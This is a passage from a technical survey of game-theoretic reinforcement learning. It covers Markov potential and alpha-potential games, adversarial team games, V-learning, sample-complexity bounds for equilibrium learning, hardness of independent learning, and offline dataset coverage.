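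The resulting policy depends on the step number, and requiring a stationary policy makes the problem hard again. Park and colleagues turned a two-player general-sum turn-based game into a zero-sum game on a triangle by adding a third player who only absorbs the others' gains and losses. They showed that approximating a perfect stationary CCE of such games to within some constant is PPAD-hard. A similar construction works on a path of four players. The only connected networks that contain neither a triangle nor such a path are stars, in which one central player interacts with all the others and they do not interact with each other.

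### One player controls the transitions

Star networks are tractable if the central player controls all the transitions. In the simplest case, there are two players with opposed interests, and only one of them, Max, affects the next state. Research on such single-controller games goes back at least to Filar and Raghavan (1984).

Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted fraction of time that play spends in state $s$ with Max choosing $a$. Because Min has no influence on where play goes, these fractions depend on Max's policy alone. In each state Min simply picks the action that is worst for Max on average. The whole game becomes one linear program:

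$$\max_{d \ge 0,\, v} \sum_s v(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v(s) \le \sum_a d(s,a)\, r(s,a,b) \ \text{ for all } s, b,$$
$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s' .$$

Max's policy chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $d(s,a)$, and the dual program gives Min's policy. If every state has positive starting probability, the policies are optimal from every state. In a star, the program has one copy of the first constraint for each outer player. The program has an exact rational solution, which linear programming finds in polynomial time even if $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1.

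If Min also influences the transitions, the fractions depend on both policies, so the constraints contain products of unknowns. The game that repeats or stops has this form, and its value is irrational. Zero-sum rewards matter too, because a general-sum matrix game is a single-controller game with one state.

The guarantee for star networks requires more than rewards that form a star. In a security game from Park and colleagues, for example, a group of attackers plays against many users, each of whom picks an internet address. The users' choices also affect how well each address is protected in future. This links every user to every other user, so the network contains triangles and the guarantee does not apply.

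### Markov potential games

In the next class, all the players climb the same hill. A Markov potential game has a function $\Phi$ of the state and the joint policy such that

$$V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi_i, \pi_{-i}}(s) = \Phi^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}}(s) - \Phi^{\pi_i, \pi_{-i}}(s)$$

for every player $i$, every state and every change of that player's policy. Any policy profile that maximises $\Phi$ from every state is a Nash equilibrium. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that one of the equilibria is always deterministic.

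They also showed that the players can find an equilibrium without coordinating. In independent policy gradient, each player repeatedly adjusts their action probabilities in the direction that raises their own value fastest. The potential $\Phi$ and $V_i$ differ only by a term that player $i$ can't affect, so they have the same gradient with respect to $\pi_i$. The players' simultaneous adjustments therefore add up to one gradient step on $\Phi$.

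With a small enough step size, each step raises $\Phi$ by at least a constant times the squared distance moved. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the steps must eventually become tiny, which means the policies are near a stationary point. In most optimisation problems, a stationary point need not be a global optimum. But with the other players' policies fixed, player $i$ faces a Markov decision process, where every stationary point is a global optimum if the starting distribution covers all the states. So every player is close to a best response.

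The number of steps that Leonardos and colleagues prove sufficient is

$$\frac{16\, n\, \gamma\, D^2 S A_{\max} \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \epsilon^2} ,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has, $\Phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential, and values are not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The mismatch coefficient $D$ is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, between the discounted fraction of time spent in a state and its starting probability. For two players with two actions each, ten states, $\gamma = 0.9$, $D = 10$, $\Phi_{\max} = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $6 \times 10^{11}$ steps. If the players have to estimate gradients from samples, the dependence on accuracy worsens to $1/\epsilon^6$.

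These bounds seem very pessimistic. In an experiment with eight players choosing among four locations, Leonardos and colleagues used a step size about 10,000 times larger than the theory allows, and all ten runs still reached a deterministic equilibrium.

The dependence on $D$ reflects a real problem, however, which can arise even with a single player. In state A, the player can stay and earn 0.1 or move to state B and earn nothing. In B, the player can work and earn 1 or rest and earn nothing, and stays in B either way. Suppose play starts in A and the current policy is to stay in A and rest in B. The gradient for B is zero because play never reaches it, and the gradient for A doesn't favor moving because the player would rest in B. Policy gradient is therefore stuck, although moving to B and working would be worth nine times as much at $\gamma = 0.9$. Starting in B with probability 0.001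 makes the gradient for B nonzero, but then $D$ is about 900 and the bound grows with its square.

Natural policy gradient rescales each policy update so that it depends less on how often play visits a state. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves convergence but gives no rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (2023) improves the iteration count's dependence on the error $\epsilon$ to $1/\epsilon$ when each player's best action is better than the next best by a fixed margin. It also assumes that play visits every state under every policy.

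### Agreement within states is not enough

If all players receive the same reward in every state, their common value is a potential. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) treats these cooperative games as a subclass of Markov potential games. A planner with the full model can treat the team as one player who chooses joint actions and solve the resulting Markov decision process exactly, without gradients. Independent learning is useful when nobody can coordinate the team or the table of joint actions is too large.

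A Markov game may not be a potential game even if the rewards in each state form one. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states and no conflict over actions within either. Player 1 always receives a reward of 2 in state 0, and player 2 always receives a reward of 2 in state 1, whatever they do. Each player picks 0 or 1. The game stays in the same state if the picks match and switches if they differ.

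The rewards in each state are constant, so any constant function is a potential for that state. But player 1 wants to be in state 0 and player 2 wants to be in state 1. In state 0, player 1 wants their actions to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Under any pair of deterministic policies, one player would want to switch, so the game has no deterministic equilibrium and cannot be a Markov potential game.

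A Markov game may have no exact potential even when its players prefer the same states. In another example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players earn the most by coordinating but disagree about which coordinated choice is best, and play continues only as long as both choose a particular action. Each player's policy therefore affects how long the other collects rewards, which mixes the players' individual payoff terms in a way that no single function can match. A Markov game with a potential game in every state is a Markov potential game if the players' actions do not affect the transitions.

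### Approximate potentials

Exact potentials are rare, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines an $\alpha$-potential game, in which the change in a player's value when that player alone changes policy may differ from the change in $\Phi$ by up to $\alpha$. If a policy profile brings $\Phi$ within $\epsilon$ of its maximum from every state, no player can gain more than $\alpha + \epsilon$ by deviating, so the profile is an $(\alpha + \epsilon)$-Nash equilibrium.

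Guo and colleagues proved that every finite Markov game is an $\alpha$-potential game for some $\alpha$. This doesn't make every game tractable, since $\alpha$ may be as large as the most a player could gain. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), which covers learning from fixed datasets, describes optimising the potential as a way around PPAD-completeness, but this is only true for gaps above $\alpha$, and only if one can optimise the potential.

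The framework is most informative for nearly cooperative games. If values are multiplied by $1-\gamma$ and each player's reward differs from a common team reward by at most $\kappa$, then each player's value is within $\kappa$ of the team's. Using the team's value as the potential therefore gives $\alpha \le 2\kappa$. Guo and colleagues also study congestion games, in which players share resources such as roads and the total use of each resource affects the next state. Their bound on $\alpha$ grows with the numbers of states and resources and shrinks as the number of players increases, because each player then has less influence.

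*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, September 2026) extended the theory to players who see only the state and their own costs. After $T$ rounds, the average Nash gap is of order $T^{-1/4}$ if the players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, and $T^{-2/15}$ if they update after every step. Ignoring constants, an average gap of 0.01 takes $10^8$ rounds in the first case and $10^{15}$ in the second. There are also error terms that don't shrink with $T$, which reflect $\alpha$, biased estimates and how strongly one player's action can affect the next state. The bounds contain no mismatch coefficient, but they assume that if all players keep exploring, play gets from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability.

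Other work from 2026 applies the idea in continuous time. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) constructs approximate potentials for games in which random noise affects the state, and bounds $\alpha$. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) treats linear systems with quadratic costs. Etesami reports that Plank and Zhang proved linear convergence for some games of this kind. Each iteration shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of iterations needed to reach error $\epsilon$ grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

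### A team against one opponent

In an adversarial team game, several players who share the same reward face one opponent, who loses whatever the team gains in total. The team members randomise independently.

A team without a shared signal differs from a single player. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if the teammates match each other but not the opponent. In one Nash equilibrium, everyone randomises evenly and the team wins a quarter of the time. In another, everyone always picks 1 and the team never wins, since a teammate who switches alone only breaks the match. So the game has no single value, and an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium may find one that is bad for the team.

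*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for any number of teammates.

1. The opponent computes a best response to the team's current policies.
2. Each teammate takes a small policy-gradient step against that response. Together, these steps improve the team's worst-case payoff.
3. When the steps become small, a linear program computes a suitable policy for the opponent.

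The last step is necessary because not every best response by the opponent belongs to an equilibrium. When both teammates randomise evenly in the matching game, always picking 0 is a best response for the opponent, but both teammates would then move towards 1. They have no incentive to change their strategies only if the opponent also randomises evenly.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the game, the mismatch coefficient and $1/\epsilon$. Improving the dependence on $1/\epsilon$ to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ is unlikely in general. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) proves that the problem without states is complete for CLS, the class of problems that amount to finding a point where gradient descent stops. The hardness comes from potential games with many players and compactly described rewards. CLS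 contains UEOPL, so the cryptographic evidence against fast algorithms for UEOPL also applies to CLS.

All members of the team must have identical rewards. If two teammates could have different rewards, the model would include every two-player general-sum game, with an added opponent whose actions have no effect and whose reward is the negative of the teammates' total.

### Convex utilities

In a convex Markov game, a player's utility can be any concave function of the player's occupancy measure, rather than a sum of rewards as in the games so far. The occupancy measure gives the discounted fraction of time the player spends on each state-action pair. Such a utility can reward a robot for exploring widely or for imitating an expert's behaviour. For instance, if a player has one state and two actions, the utility can make an even mixture of the actions strictly better than any other choice,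 which no fixed rewards for the two actions could do.

The utility doesn't split into per-step rewards, so there is no Bellman equation and value iteration is impossible. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first algorithms with convergence guarantees for two players with opposed utilities. A player's utility is concave in the occupancy measure, so every local optimum is global when the opponent's policy is fixed, even though the utility is not concave in the policy.

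This alone does not make gradient methods converge, since they can cycle even in zero-sum matrix games. Kalogiannis and colleagues therefore subtract a small multiple of the squared length of the maximising player's occupancy measure. That player then has exactly one best response, which changes gradually as the opponent's policy changes. The maximising player can therefore stay close to its best response while the minimising player takes slow gradient steps. The numbers of iterations and samples are polynomial in $1/\epsilon$, the numbers of states and actions, and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

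Every state needs a positive starting probability. Recovering a policy from an occupancy measure can magnify errors by a factor of up to

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma) \min_s \mu(s)} ,$$

which is 20,000 for 100 equally likely states and $\gamma = 0.99$. If some state's starting probability is zero, the bound is infinite. With general-sum utilities, the class contains every discounted Markov game, so finding stationary equilibria is PPAD-hard.

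### Testing a given game

For networks, the test is a finite calculation. Fix the state and all actions except those of two players $j$ and $k$ other than $i$. Player $i$'s reward is pairwise exactly when

$$r_i(a_j, a_k) - r_i(a_j', a_k) - r_i(a_j, a_k') + r_i(a_j', a_k') = 0$$

for every such choice. The probability of each next state must pass the same test for every pair of players. In the Take/Pass game it fails, because the probability of the bad second round is 1 if both take and 0 otherwise, which makes the left side 1.

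If the differences are small, a linear program can find the nearest game in the class, and an equilibrium of that game may be good enough. Suppose each player's rewards span a range of at most 1, and values carry the factor $1-\gamma$. If rewards differ between the two games by at most $\kappa$ and next-state probabilities by at most $\tau$ in total variation distance, then any policy's value differs by at most $\kappa + \gamma\tau/(1-\gamma)$. An $\epsilon$-equilibrium of the nearby game therefore has a gap of at most

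$$\epsilon + 2\kappa + \frac{2\gamma\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

in the original. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.001 adds only 0.002 to the bound, while a transition error of the same size adds 0.198. Games that almost satisfy the control condition need much more care than games with almost pairwise rewards.

Potential games are harder to recognise, because the definition involves infinitely many policies. A cycle of policy changes can show that a game has no potential. Suppose player 1 changes policy, then player 2 does, then player 1 changes back, then player 2 changes back. If the game has an exact potential $\Phi$, the players' gains from their own moves must sum to zero, because $\Phi$ returns to its starting value. If it has an $\alpha$-potential, each move contributes an error of at most $\alpha$, so the sum is at most $4\alpha$ in absolute value.

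In the game where the players want to be in different states, each player has two deterministic policies that together form a cycle in which every move gains the mover 1.8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ (again with the factor $1-\gamma$). The gains total 7.2, so $\alpha$ is at least 1.8. No change of policy in this game can gain more than 1.8, so a constant function achieves that $\alpha$, and the potential framework is useless here. A cycle whose gains add to zero is weaker evidence, since the gains in a different cycle might not. For an upper bound on $\alpha$, Guo and colleagues formulate a linear program with finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints, one for each possible change of policy.

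## Learning equilibria by playing the game

If the model is unknown, the learner has to collect samples, either from a simulator or by playing the game. The biggest factor in how many samples it needs is whether that number grows with the product of the players' action counts or only with their sum.

The bounds below are for games with $S$ states, $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, so values can be as large as $H$. They omit constants and logarithmic factors. In two-player games, the players have $A$ and $B$ actions. Discounted games reduce to the finite-horizon case by truncation.

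### Two players with a simulator

With a simulator, a learner can draw $N$ samples for every step, state and pair of actions, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and solve the estimated game backwards from the last step. The average of $N$ values between 0 and $H$ has an error of about $H/\sqrt N$, and over $H$ steps the errors add up to about $H^2/\sqrt N$. For a gap of $\epsilon$, the learner needs about $N = H^4/\epsilon^2$ samples for each of the $HSAB$ combinations. The total is about $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ transitions, as many as in $H^4SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes of play.

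This simple calculation overestimates the number of samples needed. In 2020 Zhang, Kakade, Başar and Yang proved that about $SAB/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ samples are enough to approximate the value of a discounted game in this way. In 2022 Li, Chi, Wei and Chen replaced the product $AB$ with the sum $A+B$ by choosing adaptively which actions to sample. Their method needs $H^4S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ transitions, equivalent to $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

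That matches the lower bound listed in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020). The bound comes from games where only one player has a choice. These are Markov decision processes, and finding a good policy for one with $A$ actions can take $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The larger of $A$ and $B$ is at least half their sum, so the same bound holds with $A+B$ in place of $A$.

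### Self-play without a simulator

Self-play algorithms choose actions for both players. To find informative states, they optimistically add a bonus to the estimated value of any action they have rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as data accumulate. In a zero-sum game, an estimate that is optimistic for Max is pessimistic for Min, so the algorithms keep an upper and a lower estimate of each value.

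Optimistic Nash value iteration recomputes upper and lower value estimates backwards from the last step as new data arrive. Max plays according to the upper estimates and Min according to the lower ones, so the matrix game in each state is no longer zero-sum. An early version computed a Nash equilibrium of this game, but finding one is PPAD-hard. Later versions instead compute a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), which linear programming finds quickly. As the two estimates approach each other, the matrix game becomes zero-sum again, and the players' marginal strategies in the CCE approach a Nash equilibrium.

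*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) credits Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin with the best bound for this approach, $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Their algorithm stores about $S^2ABH$ numbers. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm with the same sample complexity that uses less memory.

Nash Q-learning stores no transition probabilities. After each step, it updates only the estimates for the state and pair of actions that just occurred. Bai and colleagues proved that $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Their bound is linear in $S$ because the algorithm uses each sample only once, to update a value that does not depend on that sample. At the time, the bounds for value iteration grew at least as fast as $S^2$.

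The product $AB$ appears in both methods because they estimate a separate number for each pair of actions.

### How V-learning avoids the product

V-learning stores a value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step and a probability distribution over the player's own actions. Each player runs it separately.

1. In state $s$ at step $h$, the player draws an action from the current distribution for that state and step.
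2. The player observes a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and moves the stored value part of the way towards $r + V_{h+1}(s')$ plus a bonus.
3. The player passes the chosen action and the loss $(H - r - V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ to a bandit algorithm, which updates the distribution.

A bandit algorithm learns only from the losses of the actions it chose. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed action. An adversarial bandit algorithm keeps regret low for any sequence of losses, and this guarantee does not depend on how many actions the opponent has.

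A matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1 shows why this replaces $AB$ with $A+B$. After $t$ rounds, Max's average payoff is at most about $\sqrt{A/t}$ below what the best fixed action would have earned against Min's average play. For Min, the corresponding amount is $\sqrt{B/t}$. When we add the two inequalities, the payoffs actually received cancel. What remains is the Nash gap of the two average strategies, so

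$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{A/t} + \sqrt{B/t} .$$

The gap is below $\epsilon$ after about $2(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ rounds. If each player has 100 actions, $A+B$ is 200, while the payoff table has 10,000 entries. Neither player has to fill in that table or even see the other's actions.

In a Markov game the losses also change because $V_{h+1}$ is still being learned. The bandit guarantee still holds, but early visits to a state used poor estimates of $V_{h+1}$ and should count for less. V-learning therefore gives the $t$-th visit a weight of $(H+1)/(H+t)$ in the update of step 2, where an ordinary average would use $1/t$. For $H = 10$ and $t = 100$, the weight is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Errors then grow by a factor of at most $1 + 1/H$ from one step to the next, and so by a factor of less than 2.72 over the whole game.

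The total cost follows from a short calculation. With these weights, the average regret after $t$ visits is about $\sqrt{HA/t}$, where $A$ is now the larger of the two action counts, and values are $H$ times as large as the losses. In $K$ episodes, a state receives about $K/S$ visits at each step. Adding up $H$ steps gives a gap of about

$$H \cdot H \sqrt{\frac{HA}{K/S}} = \sqrt{\frac{H^5SA}{K}},$$

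so $K = H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough.

| Method for two-player zero-sum games | Episodes for a gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Nash Q-learning (Bai and colleagues) | $H^5SAB/\epsilon^2$ |
| Nash V-learning (Bai and colleagues) | $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Optimistic Nash value iteration (Liu and colleagues) | $H^3SAB/\epsilon^2$ |
| V-learning (Jin and colleagues) | $H^5S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2$ |
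| Lower bound | $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ |

V-learning has a better bound than value iteration only if both players have more than $H^2$ actions. For a game of ten steps, that means more than 100 actions each. Based on these bounds, value iteration is the better choice for games with long horizons and few actions.

V-learning's final distributions need not be an equilibrium. As in the matrix game, the guarantee is for an average over past play, which is awkward to carry out in a Markov game. Each player first picks a past episode at random. In each state, the player then picks a visit to that state from before that episode, giving later visits more weight, and uses the distribution from that visit. The episode of that visit becomes the reference point for the next step, because the loss at each visit was based on the next step's values at that time. The resulting policy depends on the history,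 and each player has to store distributions from the entire learning phase. For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues give a variant that outputs a Markov policy, but the players must exchange information once at the end.

### Many players

Learning a Nash equilibrium takes prohibitively many samples when there are many players, even in games with one state. If $m$ players have two actions each, there are $2^m$ joint actions. Lower bounds beginning with Babichenko's show that, for some constant gap, finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require observing the payoffs of exponentially many joint actions, even with unlimited computing power. The proofs use games in which a long line is hidden in a high-dimensional cube and any approximate equilibrium reveals where the line ends. Each observed payoff reveals only a small part of the cube, so the learner must either follow the line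 for exponentially many steps or find its end by luck.

Exponentially many samples are also enough, because the learner can estimate the whole game and then solve it. Liu and colleagues give a bound of $H^4S^2\prod_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ episodes for this approach, where $A_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions. For ten players with ten actions each, $\prod_i A_i$ is ten billion. With two or three players it is manageable, and the obstacle to finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is computation.

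Learning a CCE avoids the exponential dependence on the number of players because its conditions concern one player at a time. Each player's average payoff must be at least what any fixed action would have earned, and low regret guarantees this up to a small error. In a one-state game, $m$ players can each run a bandit algorithm, and the number of rounds needed depends on the largest $A_i$ instead of the product of all the $A_i$. The record of play is then an approximate CCE, including any correlation between the players' choices. A Nash equilibrium would require the players to randomise independently, which might produce joint actions they have rarely or never tried.

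### Backward induction with a known model

With a full model, a nonstationary CCE is easy to compute by backward induction. The procedure is the same as for Nash equilibria of finite-horizon games, except that each matrix game needs only a CCE, which can be found by a linear program with one variable per joint action and one constraint for each action of each player.

*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step game. Player 1 first chooses between Stop, which earns 1.25 and ends the game, and Enter, which earns nothing and leads to the second step. There, each player chooses Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, players 1 and 2 earn 2 and 1 respectively. If both choose Stravinsky, they earn 1 and 2. If their choices differ, they earn nothing.

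1. At the second step, one CCE uses a fair coin to choose between "both Bach" and "both Stravinsky". It is worth 1.5 to each player.
2. At the first step, Enter is therefore worth 1.5 to player 1 and Stop is worth 1.25, so player 1 enters.

The result is a CCE of the whole game. If player 1 deviates, they ignore the coin, so their best options are to stop, which earns 1.25, or to enter and always choose Bach, which earns 1 on average. Player 2 earns 1.5 and could get at most 1 by ignoring the coin.

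But the linear program could also have returned "both Stravinsky" for the second step. Player 1 would then get only 1 from entering, and so would stop. Both policies are equilibria, and the model doesn't determine which one the players will follow.

### Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium

If the model is unknown, V-learning finds a CCE with any number of players after $H^5S\max_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With ten players who have ten actions each, the bound has a factor of ten instead of ten billion, the number of joint actions. As in the zero-sum case, the players learn separately and the resulting policy depends on the history. To play it, they need a common random seed so that they all pick the same past episodes and visits.

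The SPoCMAR algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues outputs a Markov policy instead.

1. The algorithm keeps a list of state-step pairs that it knows how to reach, along with a policy for reaching each one. It assigns the largest possible value to all other pairs.
2. It works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$, it uses the stored policies to reach different states, and the players' bandit algorithms choose the actions there. The values of step $h+1$ are already fixed.
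3. For each state, the frequencies of the joint actions chosen there become the policy for that step.
4. The algorithm plays the complete policy and counts visits. If the policy often reaches a pair that is not on the list, the algorithm adds the pair and starts again. Otherwise it outputs the policy.

Because the later steps are fixed before the earlier ones are learned, the players need only a single average per state and never have to replay old episodes. It is safe to stop because the optimistic values in step 1 can only overstate what a player would gain by deviating to an unlisted pair. If no player wants to deviate even with these values, and the policy rarely reaches unlisted pairs, then the policy is an approximate CCE of the true game.

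The bound for SPoCMAR is $H^{10}S^3\max_i A_i/\epsilon^3$ episodes. This is polynomial, but for $H = 10$, $S = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ it is $10^{10}$ times the bound for V-learning.

Learning is faster if players receive exact expected payoffs and transition probabilities for each of their own actions, given how the others currently play. Under this assumption, *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) reduced the gap after $T$ iterations from order $(\log T)^5/T$ to order $(\log T)/T$. Ignoring constants, these are 6.6 and 0.0009 at $T = 10{,}000$. The result does not cover the number of samples needed to estimate the exact quantities.

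### What players give up by settling for a CCE

The players need a shared signal, because the same mixture of actions played independently may not be an equilibrium.

A CCE can also be a poor prediction of what players will do. Suppose player 1 has a third action at the second step, Brahms, which always pays player 1 less than Bach by 0.1, while player 2 earns the same from either. The coin now chooses between "player 1 Brahms, player 2 Bach" and "both Stravinsky". Player 1 earns 1.45 on average and player 2 still earns 1.5, and either could get at most 1 by ignoring the coin. This is therefore a CCE, although player 1 plays Brahms half the time and would do better with Bach whatever player 2 does.

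A correlated equilibrium rules this out by requiring that players have no reason to deviate even after seeing which action the signal recommends. V-learning can find one in $H^5S\max_i A_i^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, using bandit algorithms with a stronger guarantee called low swap regret. This means that a player could have gained little by replacing every use of one action with another, such as Brahms with Bach.

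This guarantee still assumes that players see each recommendation only when they reach the state it is for. If player 1 in the two-step game knew the coin's result from the start, stopping whenever it recommended Stravinsky would earn ½ · 2 + ½ · 1.25 = 1.625 on average, more than the 1.5 from always entering. An equilibrium in which players cannot gain by deviating even with such advance knowledge is called a normal-form correlated equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues gave the first algorithm for Markov games that finds one in time polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game, for a fixed number $n$ of players. It works backwards but accepts only correlated equilibria in which a player's expected payoff is the same whatever the recommendation, so knowing the recommendation in advance does not help. "Both Bach" meets this condition, but the fair coin does not.

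The running time is $S(A_{\max}H/\epsilon)^{O(n)}$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. The algorithm needs a full model. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard if recommendations must be independent across states. This holds for many players with compactly described payoffs, and for three players when the allowed gap is exponentially small.

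### Why independent learning fails

In matrix games, players can run no-regret algorithms independently, with no shared signal while learning, and the empirical distribution of their play is an approximate CCE. This does not generally hold in Markov games.

A player cannot efficiently guarantee low regret against every possible opponent. Bai and colleagues showed that even with two states and two actions per player, an efficient algorithm with this guarantee could be used to learn parity with noise, a problem cryptographers rely on being hard. The task is to find a hidden set of bit positions from examples labeled by whether the number of ones in those positions is odd, where some labels are wrong. An opponent can encode this problem in a policy that changes from episode to episode.

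This left open whether low regret is possible when all players run the same well-behaved algorithm. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that it is not possible in three settings.

- For two players who use a Markov policy in each episode, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret for both unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms.
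- For three players with arbitrary policies, the same is true unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time randomised algorithms.
- For $m$ players in an unknown game, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in $m$, whatever its running time.

The first two results hold even if the algorithm has a full model, and all three hold even if it controls all the players centrally. Regret here is measured against history-dependent deviations.

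The proofs use sparse CCEs. A sparse CCE is a CCE that is a mixture of a limited number $T$ of policy profiles, in each of which the players randomise independently. If players learn independently for $T$ episodes with low regret, the mixture of the profiles they used is a sparse CCE. So it is enough to show that sparse CCEs are hard to find by any method.

Foster and colleagues turn a two-player matrix game into a Markov game in which the players repeat the matrix game many times. A deviating player doesn't know which of the $T$ profiles the others are following, but can work it out from their actions. The deviator starts with equal weights on all $T$ profiles and, after each round, shifts weight towards those that predicted the observed actions well. After roughly $(\ln T)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, the predictions are accurate to within about $\epsilon$ on average. For a million profiles and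 $\epsilon = 0.1$, this takes about 1,400 rounds.

The deviator can then choose a best response to the predicted play in every round. In a CCE, neither player can profit from deviating this way, so the predicted strategies for a typical round are an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game, which is PPAD-hard to find.

This result doesn't apply to V-learning and SPoCMAR because their output is not sparse. They use the shared signal to make a new random choice at every step, so the number of profiles in the mixture can grow exponentially with $H$, and a deviating player can't identify the current profile in time. Foster and colleagues note that the policies V-learning uses during its learning phase can't have low regret in general, assuming PPAD is hard.

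Players can learn independently if they play enough episodes. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm for general-sum games that reaches a CCE with a gap of order $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ after $T$ episodes. Players update their policies slowly at early steps and quickly at late ones, so the mix of states reached at later steps changes slowly enough for them to learn there. For $H = 10$, halving the gap takes about 1,300 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for V-learning.

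For a fixed discount factor, only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps matter, so the number of episodes becomes quasipolynomial in $1/\epsilon$. The formula still gives more than $10^{66}$ episodes at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, with values of up to 10. It also assumes that after each episode, players learn the exact expected payoff of each of their actions in every state. If they see only their own states, actions and costs, the guarantee requires that play reaches every state with at least some fixed probability as long as all players keep exploring.

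Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that, for any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds sparse CCEs whose gap shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD in the form without the tilde, which is now known to be false. However, the form with the tilde is enough for the matrix-game lower bound used in their proof.

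## Deciding whether a fixed dataset can reveal an equilibrium

An offline learner cannot try an action to find out what it does, and some datasets do not determine an equilibrium no matter how large they are. Most results below are for two-player zero-sum games with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

### The dataset and what it covers

The dataset consists of $n$ recorded episodes. For each step $h$, it lists the state $s$, Max's action $a$, Min's action $b$, the reward and the next state. Whoever produced the records followed some logging policy, which the learner may not know and in which the players' choices may be correlated. Let $d_h^{D}(s,a,b)$ be the probability that the logging policy reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and picks the actions $a$ and $b$ there, and let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a,b)$ be the same probability for another pair of policies $\pi$. The concentrability coefficient of $\pi$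 is

$$\max_{h,s,a,b} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{D}(s,a,b)} ,$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. The dataset covers $\pi$ if this is finite. If the coefficient is 20, anything that $\pi$ does in 10% of episodes happens in at least 0.5% of logged episodes on average. If $\pi$ ever does something that the logging policy never does, the coefficient is infinite.

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) allows the logging players to change their policies in response to earlier episodes, as long as each reward and next state comes from the game itself.

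With only one player, a dataset that covers a single optimal policy is enough. A pessimistic learner lowers its value estimate for any action with little data, so it does not favor an unfamiliar action over the covered policy.

### Covering an equilibrium is not enough

Cui and Du (2022), in *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, proved that the corresponding statement for games is false. The following pair of matrix games, which appears in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives a short proof. The entries are Max's payoffs, with rows for $a_1$ and $a_2$ and columns for $b_1$ and $b_2$:

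$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In $M_1$, Max always earns 0.5 more from $a_1$ than from $a_2$, and Min always loses 0.5 less with $b_1$ than with $b_2$, so the only equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$. $M_2$ reverses these preferences, and its only equilibrium is $(a_2, b_2)$.

Suppose the logging players chose $(a_1, b_1)$ half the time and $(a_2, b_2)$ the other half. The dataset covers both equilibria with a coefficient of 2. But every recorded payoff is 0.5, so the learner can't tell which game it is in. Let it output $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ with probability $q$.

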